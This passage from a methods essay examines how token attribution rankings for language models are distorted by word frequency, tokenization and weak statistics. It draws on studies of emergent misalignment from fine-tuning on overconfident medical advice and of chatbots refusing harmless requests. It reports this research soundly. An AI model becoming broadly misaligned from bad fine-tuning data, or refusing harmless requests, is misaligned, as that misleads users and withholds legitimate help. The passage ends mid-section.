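Masud and Parvez built their register list by hand and print it in full, but they do not report whether they fixed it before they saw the ranking. They name 19 top-ranked tokens as examples of assurance, minimisation or overgeneralisation, and 14 of these are on the list. Someone copying words from the ranking would probably have included the other five ("minimal", "solely", "without", "isn" and "doesn"), so wholesale copying is unlikely, though the ranking could still have influenced some choices.

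The list did well in Llama and worse in Qwen, which is what would happen if someone had fitted it to Llama's ranking. A real difference between the two models would produce the same pattern, so this result is only a reason for caution.

The list is also a loose measure of unwarranted certainty. It includes "no", "not", "can" and "all", which appear in almost any text, and Masud and Parvez acknowledge the overlap with function words. "Usually" and "generally" count as overgeneralisations, but careful medical writing often uses them as hedges. "Avoid" and "recommended" can appear in good advice as easily as in bad.

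### The masking experiment

Masud and Parvez also tested whether high-scoring tokens cause misalignment. They fine-tuned new, smaller models on the same medical answers but masked some tokens, leaving them out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Masked tokens stay in the text and help to predict later words, but the model isn't trained to produce them. In one condition they masked the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, and in another a random 40 per cent.

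They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to medicine, 100 times each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, Llama (1B) | Misaligned answers, Qwen (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
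| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Masking the top scorers cut the number of misaligned answers from 69 to 3 out of 800 in Llama, and from 36 to 1 in Qwen. For Llama, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 3.0 to 14.9 per cent with all tokens and 0.0 to 1.1 per cent with the top scorers masked. Those intervals account for variation between questions and between answers, but not between training runs, and each condition had only one run. Another random seed could easily change the exact size of the reductions, 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen, but is less likely to erase such a large drop in both families.

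So the ranking does find tokens that matter for misalignment, but it's much less clear that the assurance words are responsible. The mask covered about 164,000 tokens, and the corpus contains only about 22,000 register words, so at least 86 per cent of the masked tokens were something else.

The random mask is also a weak control because it removes less loss than the top-score mask, even though it removes the same number of tokens. The top tenth of tokens hold half of the total positive score, so the top 40 per cent must hold at least two-thirds, compared with about 40 per cent for a random selection. The model trained with the top scorers masked therefore had far less left to learn, and learning less from bad advice may make a model less misaligned regardless of which tokens are masked.

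*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. The researchers fine-tuned models on Python problems and masked every token to which the original model gave a probability below 0.4, about a quarter of the total. This mask depends only on a token's surprisal, not its meaning. With ordinary fine-tuning, a small Gemma model's performance on other tasks fell by 38 per cent on average. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced the drop to 8.6 per cent, and masking the most surprising quarter eliminated it. In Llama 3 8B, the surprisal mask reduced the overall change in the weights from 17.75 to 0.55.

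A mask based on surprisal might therefore prevent emergent misalignment too, but that doesn't follow directly, because losing skills and becoming misaligned may be different processes. Fine-tuning on Python barely affected how often Wu and colleagues' models refused harmful requests. The size of the weight change also can't be the whole explanation, because when Wu and colleagues used other methods to keep the change about as small, three runs still lost between 3.5 and 11 per cent on other tasks.

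The missing experiment would mask tokens that are as surprising as the top scorers but have low scores. If misalignment persisted under that mask, the scores would contain information that surprisal lacks. Masud and Parvez list a surprisal-matched mask as future work, along with masks of different sizes.

They also measured perplexity, which is the exponential of average surprisal. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. On 200 bad answers held out of training, Llama's perplexity on register words rose from 8.0 with the random mask to 29.4 with the top scorers masked, but on medical terms it rose only from 4.2 to 5.4. They take this as a sign that the model still learned the medical content. But they don't report the model's perplexity before fine-tuning. If it was already close to 5.4 on medical terms, the model trained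 with the top scorers masked had learned very little about them.

### When scores rise with frequency

A score can also favour common tokens. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* is the clearest example because it involves no averaging. A reward model is trained on human preferences and gives each response a single number, which developers then use to train a chatbot. The researchers used ten reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as the complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model gives each token one exact score, so a rare token's score is no noisier than a common one's.

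Scores still rose with a word's frequency in English. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested three versions of the question and counted the models with a statistically significant positive slope, first for frequency alone and then after controlling for sentiment (how positive or negative a word is).

| Question | Frequency alone | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
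| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Sentiment is a confounder here because positive words are both more common in English and better answers to "best". Controlling for it removes most of the pattern for "best" and some of it for "greatest". For "worst", positive words are common but make bad answers, so sentiment hides part of the frequency effect until the researchers control for it.

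The researchers compare the remaining effect to "mere exposure", the human tendency to like what is familiar. They suggest that preferences for common words may carry over to reward models from their underlying language models. The "worst" results support a real frequency effect, but the evidence for "best" is weak. Losing statistical significance doesn't prove that the slope is zero, however. If the second analysis could use only words with a sentiment rating, it had less data and would miss weaker effects.

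So the direction of the bias depends on the score, and its size can too. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests language models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, while varying how common the words are. For one type of sentence, replacing common words with very rare ones lowered accuracy from 66.6 to 65.0 per cent when the test compared the log-probabilities of the two sentences, but from 87.0 to 72.6 per cent when it used the model's yes-or-no answers. For some other sentence types, word frequency affected the log-probability test more. A researcher can't borrow a frequency correction from another paper without checking how that paper calculated its scores.

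### Corrections that pull in opposite directions

Some methods build a correction into the score. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, wanted to find words that make chatbots refuse harmless requests, such as "kill" in "How can I kill time on a long flight?". They trained a small classifier to predict a chatbot's refusals, applied integrated gradients to the classifier, and adjusted each token's score:

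adjusted score = score / frequency^β

They set β to 1, which divides the score by the token's frequency in English. They did this to rank words like "the" lower and content words higher.

Word frequencies vary far more than attribution scores do, so with β = 1 a ranking can easily become a list of rare tokens with any positive score. For example, if "kill" has a score of 0.4 and makes up one word in 10,000, its adjusted score is 4,000. An obscure token with a score of 0.001 that makes up one word in 10 million gets 10,000, so it ranks higher even though its original score was 400 times smaller. With β = 0.5, the adjusted scores would be 40 and about 3, and "kill" would stay ahead. Frequent triggers in Pu and colleagues' results include "sneak", which makes sense, and "ians", which is only a piece of a word.

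This may not matter much for their purpose. They used the top-scoring tokens as seeds for new test questions and then measured how often the actual chatbots refused to answer them, so a useless seed wastes only a little effort. But the problem would matter a great deal to someone who read the ranking as an explanation of why chatbots refuse.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, correct in the opposite direction. They wanted to know which one-word answers Llama prefers compared with Gemma. The plain difference in log-probability produced "junk" tokens that neither model would ever use as an answer, because tiny probabilities can differ by huge factors. They therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

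weighted score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The three invented tokens below show how much the choice matters. On average, A occurs once in every 100 tokens, B once in every 10,000 and C once in every 10 million.

| Token | Probability in first model | Probability in second model | Difference in log-probability | Weighted by probability | Divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 69 |
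| B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.05 | 16,100 |
| C | 0.0000001 | 0.00000015 | 0.41 | 0.00000005 | 4,100,000 |

B ranks first by the plain difference, A after weighting by probability and C after dividing by frequency.

Christian and colleagues checked their correction against a known answer. They fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority, then compared how well several scores recovered those words, and theirs did best. More tests of this kind would be useful, but this one probably gives their score a slight advantage, because the fine-tuning makes the ten words more probable and their score is higher for probable words. The test also wouldn't show whether the score misses a change that matters but leaves a token unlikely.

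In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" ranked as the answer Llama most preferred. At Gemma's end of the ranking, a pair of asterisks, used to format text in bold, came first and "Love" came second. The weighting removes tokens that neither model would use, but it doesn't limit the list to tokens that express a value.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) removes the base-rate problem by comparing the logits of every token in the vocabulary at each position, whether or not the token appears in the text. It runs a fine-tuned model and its original on ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token makes the list. Because "the" and "cake" are compared equally often, raw counts no longer favour common tokens. Logits also don't have the ceiling that limits a rise in log-probability. In a model fine-tuned on false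 facts about baking and Python code, one group of tokens the method recovered included "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery".

Even when every token is scored equally often, its score can still depend on how common it is. This happened with the ten reward models. Kocher and colleagues themselves remove common function words before they judge how relevant a list is.

### When rarity is part of the mechanism

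Sometimes a token's rarity is part of how it has its effect. All these corrections control for rarity, so in those cases they remove some of the effect the researcher is looking for.

Improbable tokens tend to have larger gradients in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that, other things being equal, the size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore has a gradient about ten times as large as one with a probability of 0.9. When they trained a model on only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25, it changed in much the same way as when they trained it on all tokens.

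Researchers disagree about whether this dominance is helpful. Yang and colleagues reduced the influence of improbable tokens and greatly improved a model's results on logic puzzles. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that giving improbable tokens more weight also improved reasoning. In a separate experiment in that paper, a model performed worse when it was prevented from generating its least likely tokens during training. The two studies used different tasks and training methods, which may explain the conflict. Both support the view that improbable tokens drive much of what a model learns, so a high score for such a token can accurately describe training.

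Token frequency also affects how trained models process text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models are less accurate at arithmetic with numbers that were rare in their training data, and worse at copying rare tokens from earlier in a text, even though copying works the same way for any token.

Whether to control for word frequency therefore depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that a reward model values freedom, frequency is a confounder, because the word "freedom" might score high just because it is common. But if the researcher wants to know which answers the reward model will encourage in a chatbot, its higher scores for common words are part of the answer, and correcting for frequency would hide them.

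The assurance words in the bad medical advice are harder to classify. In a sentence such as "You can completely ignore chest pain", "completely" would have high surprisal under the original model partly because the advice is so overconfident, and overconfidence is the property that Masud and Parvez want to study. Comparing "completely" only with equally surprising words would therefore remove some of the effect of overconfidence along with the effect of rarity. In Qwen, register words scored little higher than other surprising words after the control, but they may have been surprising because they were overconfident.

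A better control would measure rarity where overconfidence can't affect it, for example by using each word's frequency in ordinary text or its average surprisal in sound medical advice. If assurance words still stood out after that adjustment but not after controlling for their surprisal in the bad answers, their unexpectedness in those answers would be a better explanation than general rarity. If they didn't stand out even after the first adjustment, the simplest explanation would be that they are uncommon words.

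## What happens when words are split into pieces?

The examples so far have mostly treated a token as a whole word, but many tokens are only pieces of words. How a tokenizer splits a text can change a ranking even if the model responds to the words in the same way. Tokenizers split rare words the most, so the effects of splitting are easy to mistake for effects of word frequency.

### Where a tokenizer cuts

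*Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova et al., 2024) describes two common ways to build a vocabulary. One is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which GPT-4 and Llama 2 use. BPE starts with single characters or bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "tin" six times, "sin" three times and "ton" twice. The most common pair is "i" and "n", which occurs nine times, so "in" becomes an entry in the vocabulary. The next most common is "t" and "in", which occurs six times, so "tin" becomes an entry too. If the vocabulary is then full, "tin" is one token, "sin" is two ("s" and "in") and "ton" is three, so the rarer words have more pieces.

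The alternative, a unigram model, starts with a large set of candidate pieces and drops the least useful ones. Both methods rely only on statistics, so the pieces often don't match the meaningful parts of a word. "Anticlinal", a geology term for a kind of rock fold, becomes "anti, clin, al" in BERT, "antic, l, inal" in GPT-2 and "ant, ic, l, inal" in Llama 2. Someone who saw "antic" or "ant" near the top of a token ranking would probably think of pranks or insects.

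In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly word splitting depends on frequency. They ran GPT-2 on Twitter posts and counted the tokens in each word, separating words that appeared at least once per 10,000 words from rarer ones.

| Tokens in the word | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 29.9% |
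| 3 or more | 3.4% | 39.5% |

These figures include some unusual splits, because the researchers sampled ways of splitting each word instead of always using the tokenizer's default. But only 7.5 per cent of the samples for rare words differed from the default. Even if all of those came from words that are normally one token, correcting for them would raise the one-token share of rare words only to about 38 per cent.

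The sentences in *FreqBLiMP* show the same pattern. Those with common words average 7.84 words and 9.73 tokens, while those with very rare words average 7.86 words and 14.00 tokens. Each sentence has about 3.3 words chosen for their frequency, so a very rare word has about 1.3 more pieces than a common one.

Splitting words weakens the minimum counts described earlier, because they apply to tokens rather than whole words. "Anticlinal" may occur once in a corpus while its piece "al" occurs thousands of times. The piece then passes a minimum of 100, but a reader can learn almost nothing about "anticlinal" from the average for "al".

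Two equally common words can also get different log-probabilities just because one is a single token in the vocabulary and the other is split. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) studied strings close to the cut-off for entering a vocabulary, and found that models give a string significantly more probability when it is a single token than when it is split. The effect grew during training. Most of the experiments used fairly small English models, so the size of the effect in large models is less certain.

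### Joining the pieces

To rank words, a researcher has to turn the scores of each word's pieces into one number. Suppose one word has three pieces that score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another is a single token that scores 0.6.

| Rule | Three-piece word | One-token word | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.6 | Three-piece word |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.6 | One-token word |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.6 | One-token word |

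Published work uses all three rules. *TopEx* sums the Shapley values of a word's tokens before comparing two models. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum when checking attribution methods against words that people marked as important. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) takes the mean to decide which words to misspell in an attack on Polish language models.

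A word's mean score depends on how the tokenizer splits it, although Chrabąszcz and colleagues write that taking the mean makes a word's importance independent of tokenization. If a word that would score 0.6 as a single token is split into three pieces that score 0.6, 0 and 0, its mean drops to 0.2. This probably matters little for their purposes, since an attack can succeed without finding the best word to misspell. It would matter more in a list that readers take as a description of the model.

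Noise also affects the rules differently. If the scores of three pieces are independent noise with mean 0 and spread 1, their sum has a spread of 1.73 and their mean a spread of 0.58. Summing therefore makes chance extremes more likely for heavily split words, which are mostly rare already. The maximum of the three scores averages 0.85 instead of zero, and averaging over more occurrences of the word doesn't remove this bias.

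How to combine the scores of a word's pieces depends on the attribution method. Integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the change in the model's output, so summing the pieces' scores preserves that total. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *More Than Words* to add token scores into sentence scores. Deletion scores don't have this property. If a model needs both "Catal" and "onia" to recognise Catalonia, deleting either piece removes the whole effect, so summing the two scores counts it twice. It's better to delete the whole word and measure the change in the output.

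Log-probabilities should also be summed. If a model gives "happi" a probability of 0.01 and then "ness" a probability of 0.9, the probability of "happiness" is 0.009. The surprisals of the pieces are 4.61 and 0.11, and their sum, 4.71 after rounding, is the surprisal of the word. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) relies on this rule to transfer log-probabilities between models with different tokenizers. The mean, 2.36, would make "happiness" look as predictable as a one-token word with a probability of 0.095.

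Even summing the surprisals of a word's tokens can assign surprisal to the wrong word. In most current vocabularies, a token that starts a word includes the space before it, so only the next token indicates that a word has ended. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) compares "I was a mat in" with "I was a matron in". If "matron" starts with the token "mat", the probability of "mat" includes the chance that the word is "matron". The surprisal of "mat" is then too low, and the missing part is added to the surprisal of "in". The paper corrects this by counting the space after a word as part of that word.

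Scores for individual pieces can still be useful. *DePass* (2025), an attribution method, gives separate scores to "Catal" and "onia" in a prompt about which continent Catalonia belongs to. The paper suggests that a high score on one piece may show which part of the name triggers the model's memory of the whole. A researcher can use the separate scores to study single sentences and combine them by word for the ranking.

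### One fragment, many words

A fragment's average attribution combines its scores from every word that contains it. Pu and colleagues studied chatbots that refuse harmless requests. They report that both Qwen and Gemma models often react to "sneak" and "ians", and they take this as a sign of "inherited alignment artifacts", meaning quirks that models in the same family share because of how their developers trained them.

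The token "ians" could come from many words. If it comes from "Palestinians", "Bosnians" or "Zoroastrians", the models may be refusing requests that mention national or religious groups. If it comes from "civilians", they may be refusing requests about violence, and if it comes from "politicians", requests about politics. "Musicians" and "librarians" wouldn't suggest any particular reason for the refusals. The most common of these words probably have their own tokens, in which case "ians" would come mainly from rarer ones. Some of the prompts used to compute the scores came from ToxiGen, a dataset for hate speech research, so names of groups are a plausible source.

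Suppose "ians" occurs 30 times in names of groups, with a mean score of 0.7, and 70 times in names of jobs, with a mean of zero. Its overall average is 0.21, which is not typical of either set. The frequency adjustment that Pu and colleagues use probably raises it further, since "ians" is rarely a word on its own in English.

It is also unclear whether the fragment's scores reflect anything about Qwen or Gemma. Pu and colleagues trained a small classifier for each of 25 chatbots to predict its refusals, and the scores come from these classifiers rather than the chatbots. Every classifier was a DeBERTa-v3-base model, so they all split text in the same places, and they were all trained on prompts from the same two collections. The chatbots have their own tokenizers, which may never produce "ians" from the same words.

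The classifiers learned from different refusals, and those for Llama models gave a more varied set of triggers, so their shared design doesn't fully determine the triggers. If Qwen and Gemma refuse many of the same prompts, that should also make their classifiers similar. But a shared fragment shows at most that the chatbots refuse similar prompts. Retraining the classifiers from a model with a different tokenizer would show whether the same whole words appear again.

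Some fragments are harder to notice because they look like words. Truong and colleagues found that tokenizers often cut "illicit" and "illogical" after "ill", and "asymmetric" after "as". A high average attribution for "ill" might therefore come from texts about crime or bad arguments as well as illness.

### One word, many tokens

The opposite problem occurs when a word has several entries in the vocabulary. Most tokenizers treat "love", "Love" and "LOVE" as unrelated tokens, and often have another version of each with a leading space. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) found that about 40 per cent of the entries in the vocabularies of modern large models are near duplicates, which differ from another entry only by a space, a capital letter or a plural "s". According to *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026), researchers have proposed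 several remedies, but few modern models use them.

These duplicates can take up much of a list. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* prints the 22 answers that one small Llama-based reward model scored highest for "the greatest thing ever". Forms of "love" take five of the 22 places and forms of "freedom" take three. The list contains only 11 different words if we ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation. Every pair of entries that differs only by a leading space has identical scores, so the second entry adds no information.

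The paper reports that this model ranks "freedom" above "love". This holds when we compare their best-scoring forms (3.36 for "freedom" and 3.25 for "LOVE") or the averages over their printed forms (3.30 and 2.63). But "love" would come first if we counted how many forms of each word appear in the list or added up their scores. The paper's reading seems right to me only because a reward model's score for an answer shouldn't depend on how many ways the vocabulary can spell it.

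Splitting a word's occurrences among several tokens can also hide the word from a ranking by average attribution. Suppose "perfectly" occurs 60 times with a leading space, 25 times with a capital letter and 15 times without either. The word occurs 100 times in total, but a ranking that excludes tokens with fewer than 100 occurrences would leave out all three versions.

Merging the variants fixes this, but it can also combine words with different meanings. Ignoring leading spaces rarely causes that problem. Ignoring capitals, however, combines "Polish" with "polish" and "US" with "us", and ignoring a final "s" combines "arm" with "arms" and "new" with "news".

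The same word can also be split in different ways in text that a model has written. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) ran more than 11,000 trials in which they asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes a model returned the original word, spelled with different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" went in as one token and came out as "un", "bel" and "ievable", and "HIV" came out as "H" and "IV". Running the tokenizer again on the finished text makes the splits consistent, but the scores then belong to tokens that the model didn't produce.

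### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Token lists from two models often can't be compared entry by entry. *SharedSAE* (2026), a method for finding features that several language models share, gives the example of "1989", which may be one token in one model but two, "198" and "9", in another. Even if "1989" tops the first model's list and is missing from the second's, the second model may rely on the year just as much.

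*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) measured how much vocabularies overlap by dividing the number of shared entries by the number that appear in either one. The overlap was 0.64 between Qwen and Llama models but about 0.06 between Gemma and models from other families. Part of that gap may come from notation, since tokenizers use different symbols for a leading space. Researchers can compare models on shared tokens only, as *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* does for the score distributions of its ten models. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out every word that only one model has as a single token.

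Characters are a better common unit, because the text has the same characters for every model. *ABLE* (2026) divides each token's score equally among its characters and adds up the characters in each word. For example, one model might treat "1989" as a single token with a score of 0.8, while another splits it into "198", with a score of 0.6, and "9", with a score of 0.3. Each character gets 0.2 in the first model, and the four characters get 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in the second. The year's totals, 0.8 and 0.9, can then be compared.

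Dividing a token's score equally among its characters doesn't change the total for a whole word, because the characters' scores add up to the sum of the pieces' scores. The division matters only if a token crosses a word boundary, and a leading space can count as crossing one. If a token's recorded position includes the space and the software discards spaces between words, " dog" loses a quarter of its score, while a ten-letter word loses only an eleventh, so short words would rank too low.

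*Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) avoids dividing scores by cutting the text only where both tokenizers have a token boundary. In its example, one tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula", and the other into "form" and "ula". Both have a boundary after "form", so the method compares "for" plus "m" with "form", and "ula" with "ula". Such a division always exists, but in the worst case it leaves the entire text as one segment.

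Alignment is harder in some scripts because a tokenizer that works with bytes can split a character, leaving a piece with no readable text. *SharedSAE* failed to align several Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word and a Lao royal name for this reason.

### Splitting a word changes how credit is shared

Combining the scores of a word's pieces doesn't always give the score the whole word would have had. Each token is one player in the Shapley average over orders, so splitting a word adds a player and can also change the other words' shares.

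Suppose a classifier's score for a favourable review rises by 6 when a text contains both "not" and "dreadful", and doesn't change when it contains only one of them. If each word is one token, whichever is added second gets the 6, so each word averages 3 over the two orders. Now suppose the tokenizer splits "dreadful" into "dread" and "ful".

| How "dreadful" enters the model | Credit for "not" | Credit for "dreadful" (pieces summed) |
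|---|---|---|
| One token | 3 | 3 |
| Two pieces, and the model needs both | 2 | 4 |
| Two pieces, and either one is enough | 4 | 2 |

If the model needs both pieces, the last of the three tokens added gets the 6. Each token is last a third of the time, so each averages 2, and "dreadful" gets 4 in total. If either piece is enough, "not" gets the 6 unless it is added first, so it averages 4 and "dreadful" gets the other 2. The classifier gives the same output for the full text in all three cases, but "dreadful" ranks above "not", level with it or below it, depending on the case.

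*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains that Shapley values divide each joint effect equally among the features involved in it. A word split into more pieces therefore usually gets a larger share of its joint effects with other words. *groupShapley* (2021) proves that summing the Shapley values of a group's parts gives the same result as treating the group as one player if the model's output is a sum of separate effects, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. Language rarely meets these conditions, since words like "not" change the effect of other words.

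The remedy is to treat each word as one player, removing or keeping all its pieces together. This also takes less computation. Ten tokens have 1,024 possible subsets, but if they form six words, there are only 64. *The Query Channel* (2026) makes the same point about TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running a model on parts of a prompt. With a fixed number of runs, the method tests a smaller share of the subsets when the text is split more finely, so heavily split texts are likely to get less reliable scores. Zafar and colleagues found that scores for whole sentences varied less between runs than scores for tokens, which fits this explanation.

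### A procedure for handling pieces

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by mapping every token to its word before ranking. Most tokenizer software can report where each token starts and ends in the text, so this takes little work. At the same time, the researcher can merge variants that differ only by a leading space. The paper should state whether capitalized and plural forms were also merged.

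The paper should also state how it combined the scores of a word's pieces, and give the ranking under a second rule. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) is a good model to follow. It sums the token scores within each example in a prompt, then repeats the analysis with the maximum and reports the same overall trend for every attribution method. Ranking only single-token words is an even simpler check, because their sum, mean and maximum are equal. In the Twitter data, though, this would discard about 69 per cent of the rare words.

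If a fragment stays in the list, the words it came from should appear beside it, with the count and mean score for each. An entry for "ians" might read "Bosnians, 12 occurrences, 0.8; musicians, 40 occurrences, 0.0". A reader could then see that the fragment itself is not the trigger.

The last step is to compare high-scoring words with others that have the same number of pieces and a similar frequency. White and Arase's *FreqBLiMP* shows how much data such matching can exclude. Its sentences with very rare words have more tokens, so length alone might have caused the drop in accuracy on them. For each model and type of sentence, White and Arase paired each item containing very rare words with one containing common words whose token count differed by at most one.

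| Comparison | Items kept | Drop in accuracy with very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 1.5 points |
| Token counts within one | 33.6% | 2.4 points |
| Token counts equal | 20.7% | 2.7 points |

The drop grew after matching, so longer token sequences don't explain it. But the matching discarded two-thirds of the items, or four-fifths when the counts had to be equal. The remaining items are also unusual because they over-represent rare words with few pieces and common words with many. White and Arase therefore treat the result as a robustness check rather than an estimate of the effect of rarity. Matching words on both frequency and number of pieces could discard even more, so a paper that does this should report how many words it kept and which ones it discarded.

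## Which statistical tests does a token ranking need?

The tests depend on what the researcher wants to claim. To show that one token scores higher than comparable tokens, they need a standard error that allows for repetition within documents and a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the token had no effect). If they picked the token out of 20,000, they also need to correct for having searched that many. They need further evidence to claim that the token ranks first or has a large effect, because a token with a tiny effect can pass every significance test.

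### How many observations does a corpus hold?

The standard error s/√n assumes that scores are independent, but occurrences of a token in the same document share an author, a subject and often whole phrases. If "dog" scores high in one sentence of a story about a lost dog, it will probably score high in the next.

The within-document correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. It is the share of the variation in a token's scores that lies between documents rather than within them. If a token has n occurrences, with m in each document, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

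effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a token occurs 200 times, 10 times in each of 20 documents, and scores from the same document have a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size is then 200/3.7, or about 54. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.136 instead of 0.071, so an average that seemed to be three standard errors from zero is about one and a half from zero.

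Adding occurrences from the same documents barely increases the effective sample size. With 20 documents and a within-document correlation of 0.3, it can't exceed 67, even with a million occurrences. If all 200 occurrences came from one novel, the effective sample size would be about 3.

A researcher can get a sound standard error without estimating ρ by resampling whole documents, a form of bootstrapping. They draw documents at random, with replacement, until they have as many as the corpus contains, so some documents appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the token's average, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times, and take the range of the middle 95 per cent of the averages as a confidence interval. *Bootstrapping dispersion measures* (2025) applies this method to a corpus of speech from 668 speakers to find how precisely we can measure how evenly a word is used. It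 draws 500 samples of speakers, keeping everything a speaker said together in each draw.

The bootstrap fails for tokens that appear in very few documents. If a token appears in only one document, every resample that includes that document gives the same average, so the interval has zero width. The average then looks certain when there is almost no evidence for it, so a ranking still needs a minimum number of documents per token.

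*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) shows that tests can go badly wrong when they ignore which document each word comes from. The paper studies word frequencies, but attribution scores raise the same statistical problem. In its corpus of British fiction, the name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in texts by men and 169 times in texts by women. A chi-squared test, which treats every word as an independent draw, gives this difference a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 occurrences in texts by men come from one text, and a bootstrap over whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

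Lijffijt and colleagues also split 400 texts at random into two equal groups 500 times, testing 3,302 words each time. Because the groups differed only by chance, a sound test should give a p-value below 0.1 in 10 per cent of the splits, below 0.01 in 1 per cent, and so on. The chi-squared test departed from this pattern for 57.6 per cent of the words, and the log-likelihood ratio, another common word-based test, for 65 per cent. Three tests that compared frequencies text by text departed from it for only 3.6 to 4.8 per cent.

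These percentages are the shares of words with unreliable p-values, so they aren't false-positive rates. But the word-based tests gave p-values that were too low, which does produce false positives. When the researchers randomly assigned individual words instead of whole texts to the groups, the chi-squared p-values were no longer too low for any word, so the grouping of words into texts had caused the problem.

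A stricter threshold wouldn't fix the word-based tests, because their error varies from word to word and so changes the ranking. Names like "Matilda" were the most noticeable kind of word that passed the chi-squared test but failed the bootstrap.

### A permutation test for one token

A permutation test builds a null distribution by rearranging the data, so it doesn't need to assume a bell curve. Suppose a researcher claims that "perfectly" scores higher than comparable words in the same documents. One version of the test has five steps:

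1. In each document that contains "perfectly", average its scores and subtract the average score of the comparison words in that document. The comparison words should match it in frequency or surprisal if either could explain the result.
2. Average these differences over all the documents.
3. Toss a coin for each document, reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads, and average the differences again.
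4. Repeat step 3 N times, and count how many of the new averages are at least as high as the real one. Call this number b.
5. Calculate the p-value as (b + 1)/(N + 1).

The coin tosses make sense because, if "perfectly" scores no differently from the comparison words, each document's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Adding 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible ones, so the p-value is never zero.

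With few documents, a computer can try every combination of signs. For example, if "perfectly" appears in six documents and the differences are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, their average is 0.23. Three of the 64 combinations of signs give an average at least that high, so the p-value is 3/64, or 0.047.

The test flips the sign of each document's difference as a whole, so a phrase that recurs twenty times in one document can't create a false finding. It assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if there were no effect, which matters most when there are few documents. The test also counts each document once, so its average can differ from the ranking's, which is taken over occurrences.

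*Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) tests a word's score in a comparison of two corpora, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, by shuffling whole documents between them and recomputing the score each time. The method works with almost any score.

### Testing 20,000 tokens

If a researcher tests 20,000 tokens at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and none has a real effect, about 1,000 will still look significant, which is more than enough to fill a top-20 list.

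The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20,000 tokens, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0000025, which keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5 per cent.

Permutation tests struggle to reach such a low threshold. N resamples can't give a p-value below 1/(N + 1), according to *Bootstrap Test*, a software page for comparing corpora. To reach 0.0000025, a researcher needs about 400,000 permutations for each token. The model doesn't have to run again, which limits the work. But more computing can't help a token that appears in only 18 documents. It has 262,144 combinations of signs, so its p-value can't go below 0.0000038, and it will miss the threshold however large its effect.

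The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. The researcher sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/m. They find the last p-value that is at or below its own threshold, and count it and all the lower ones as findings. Here are ten invented p-values:

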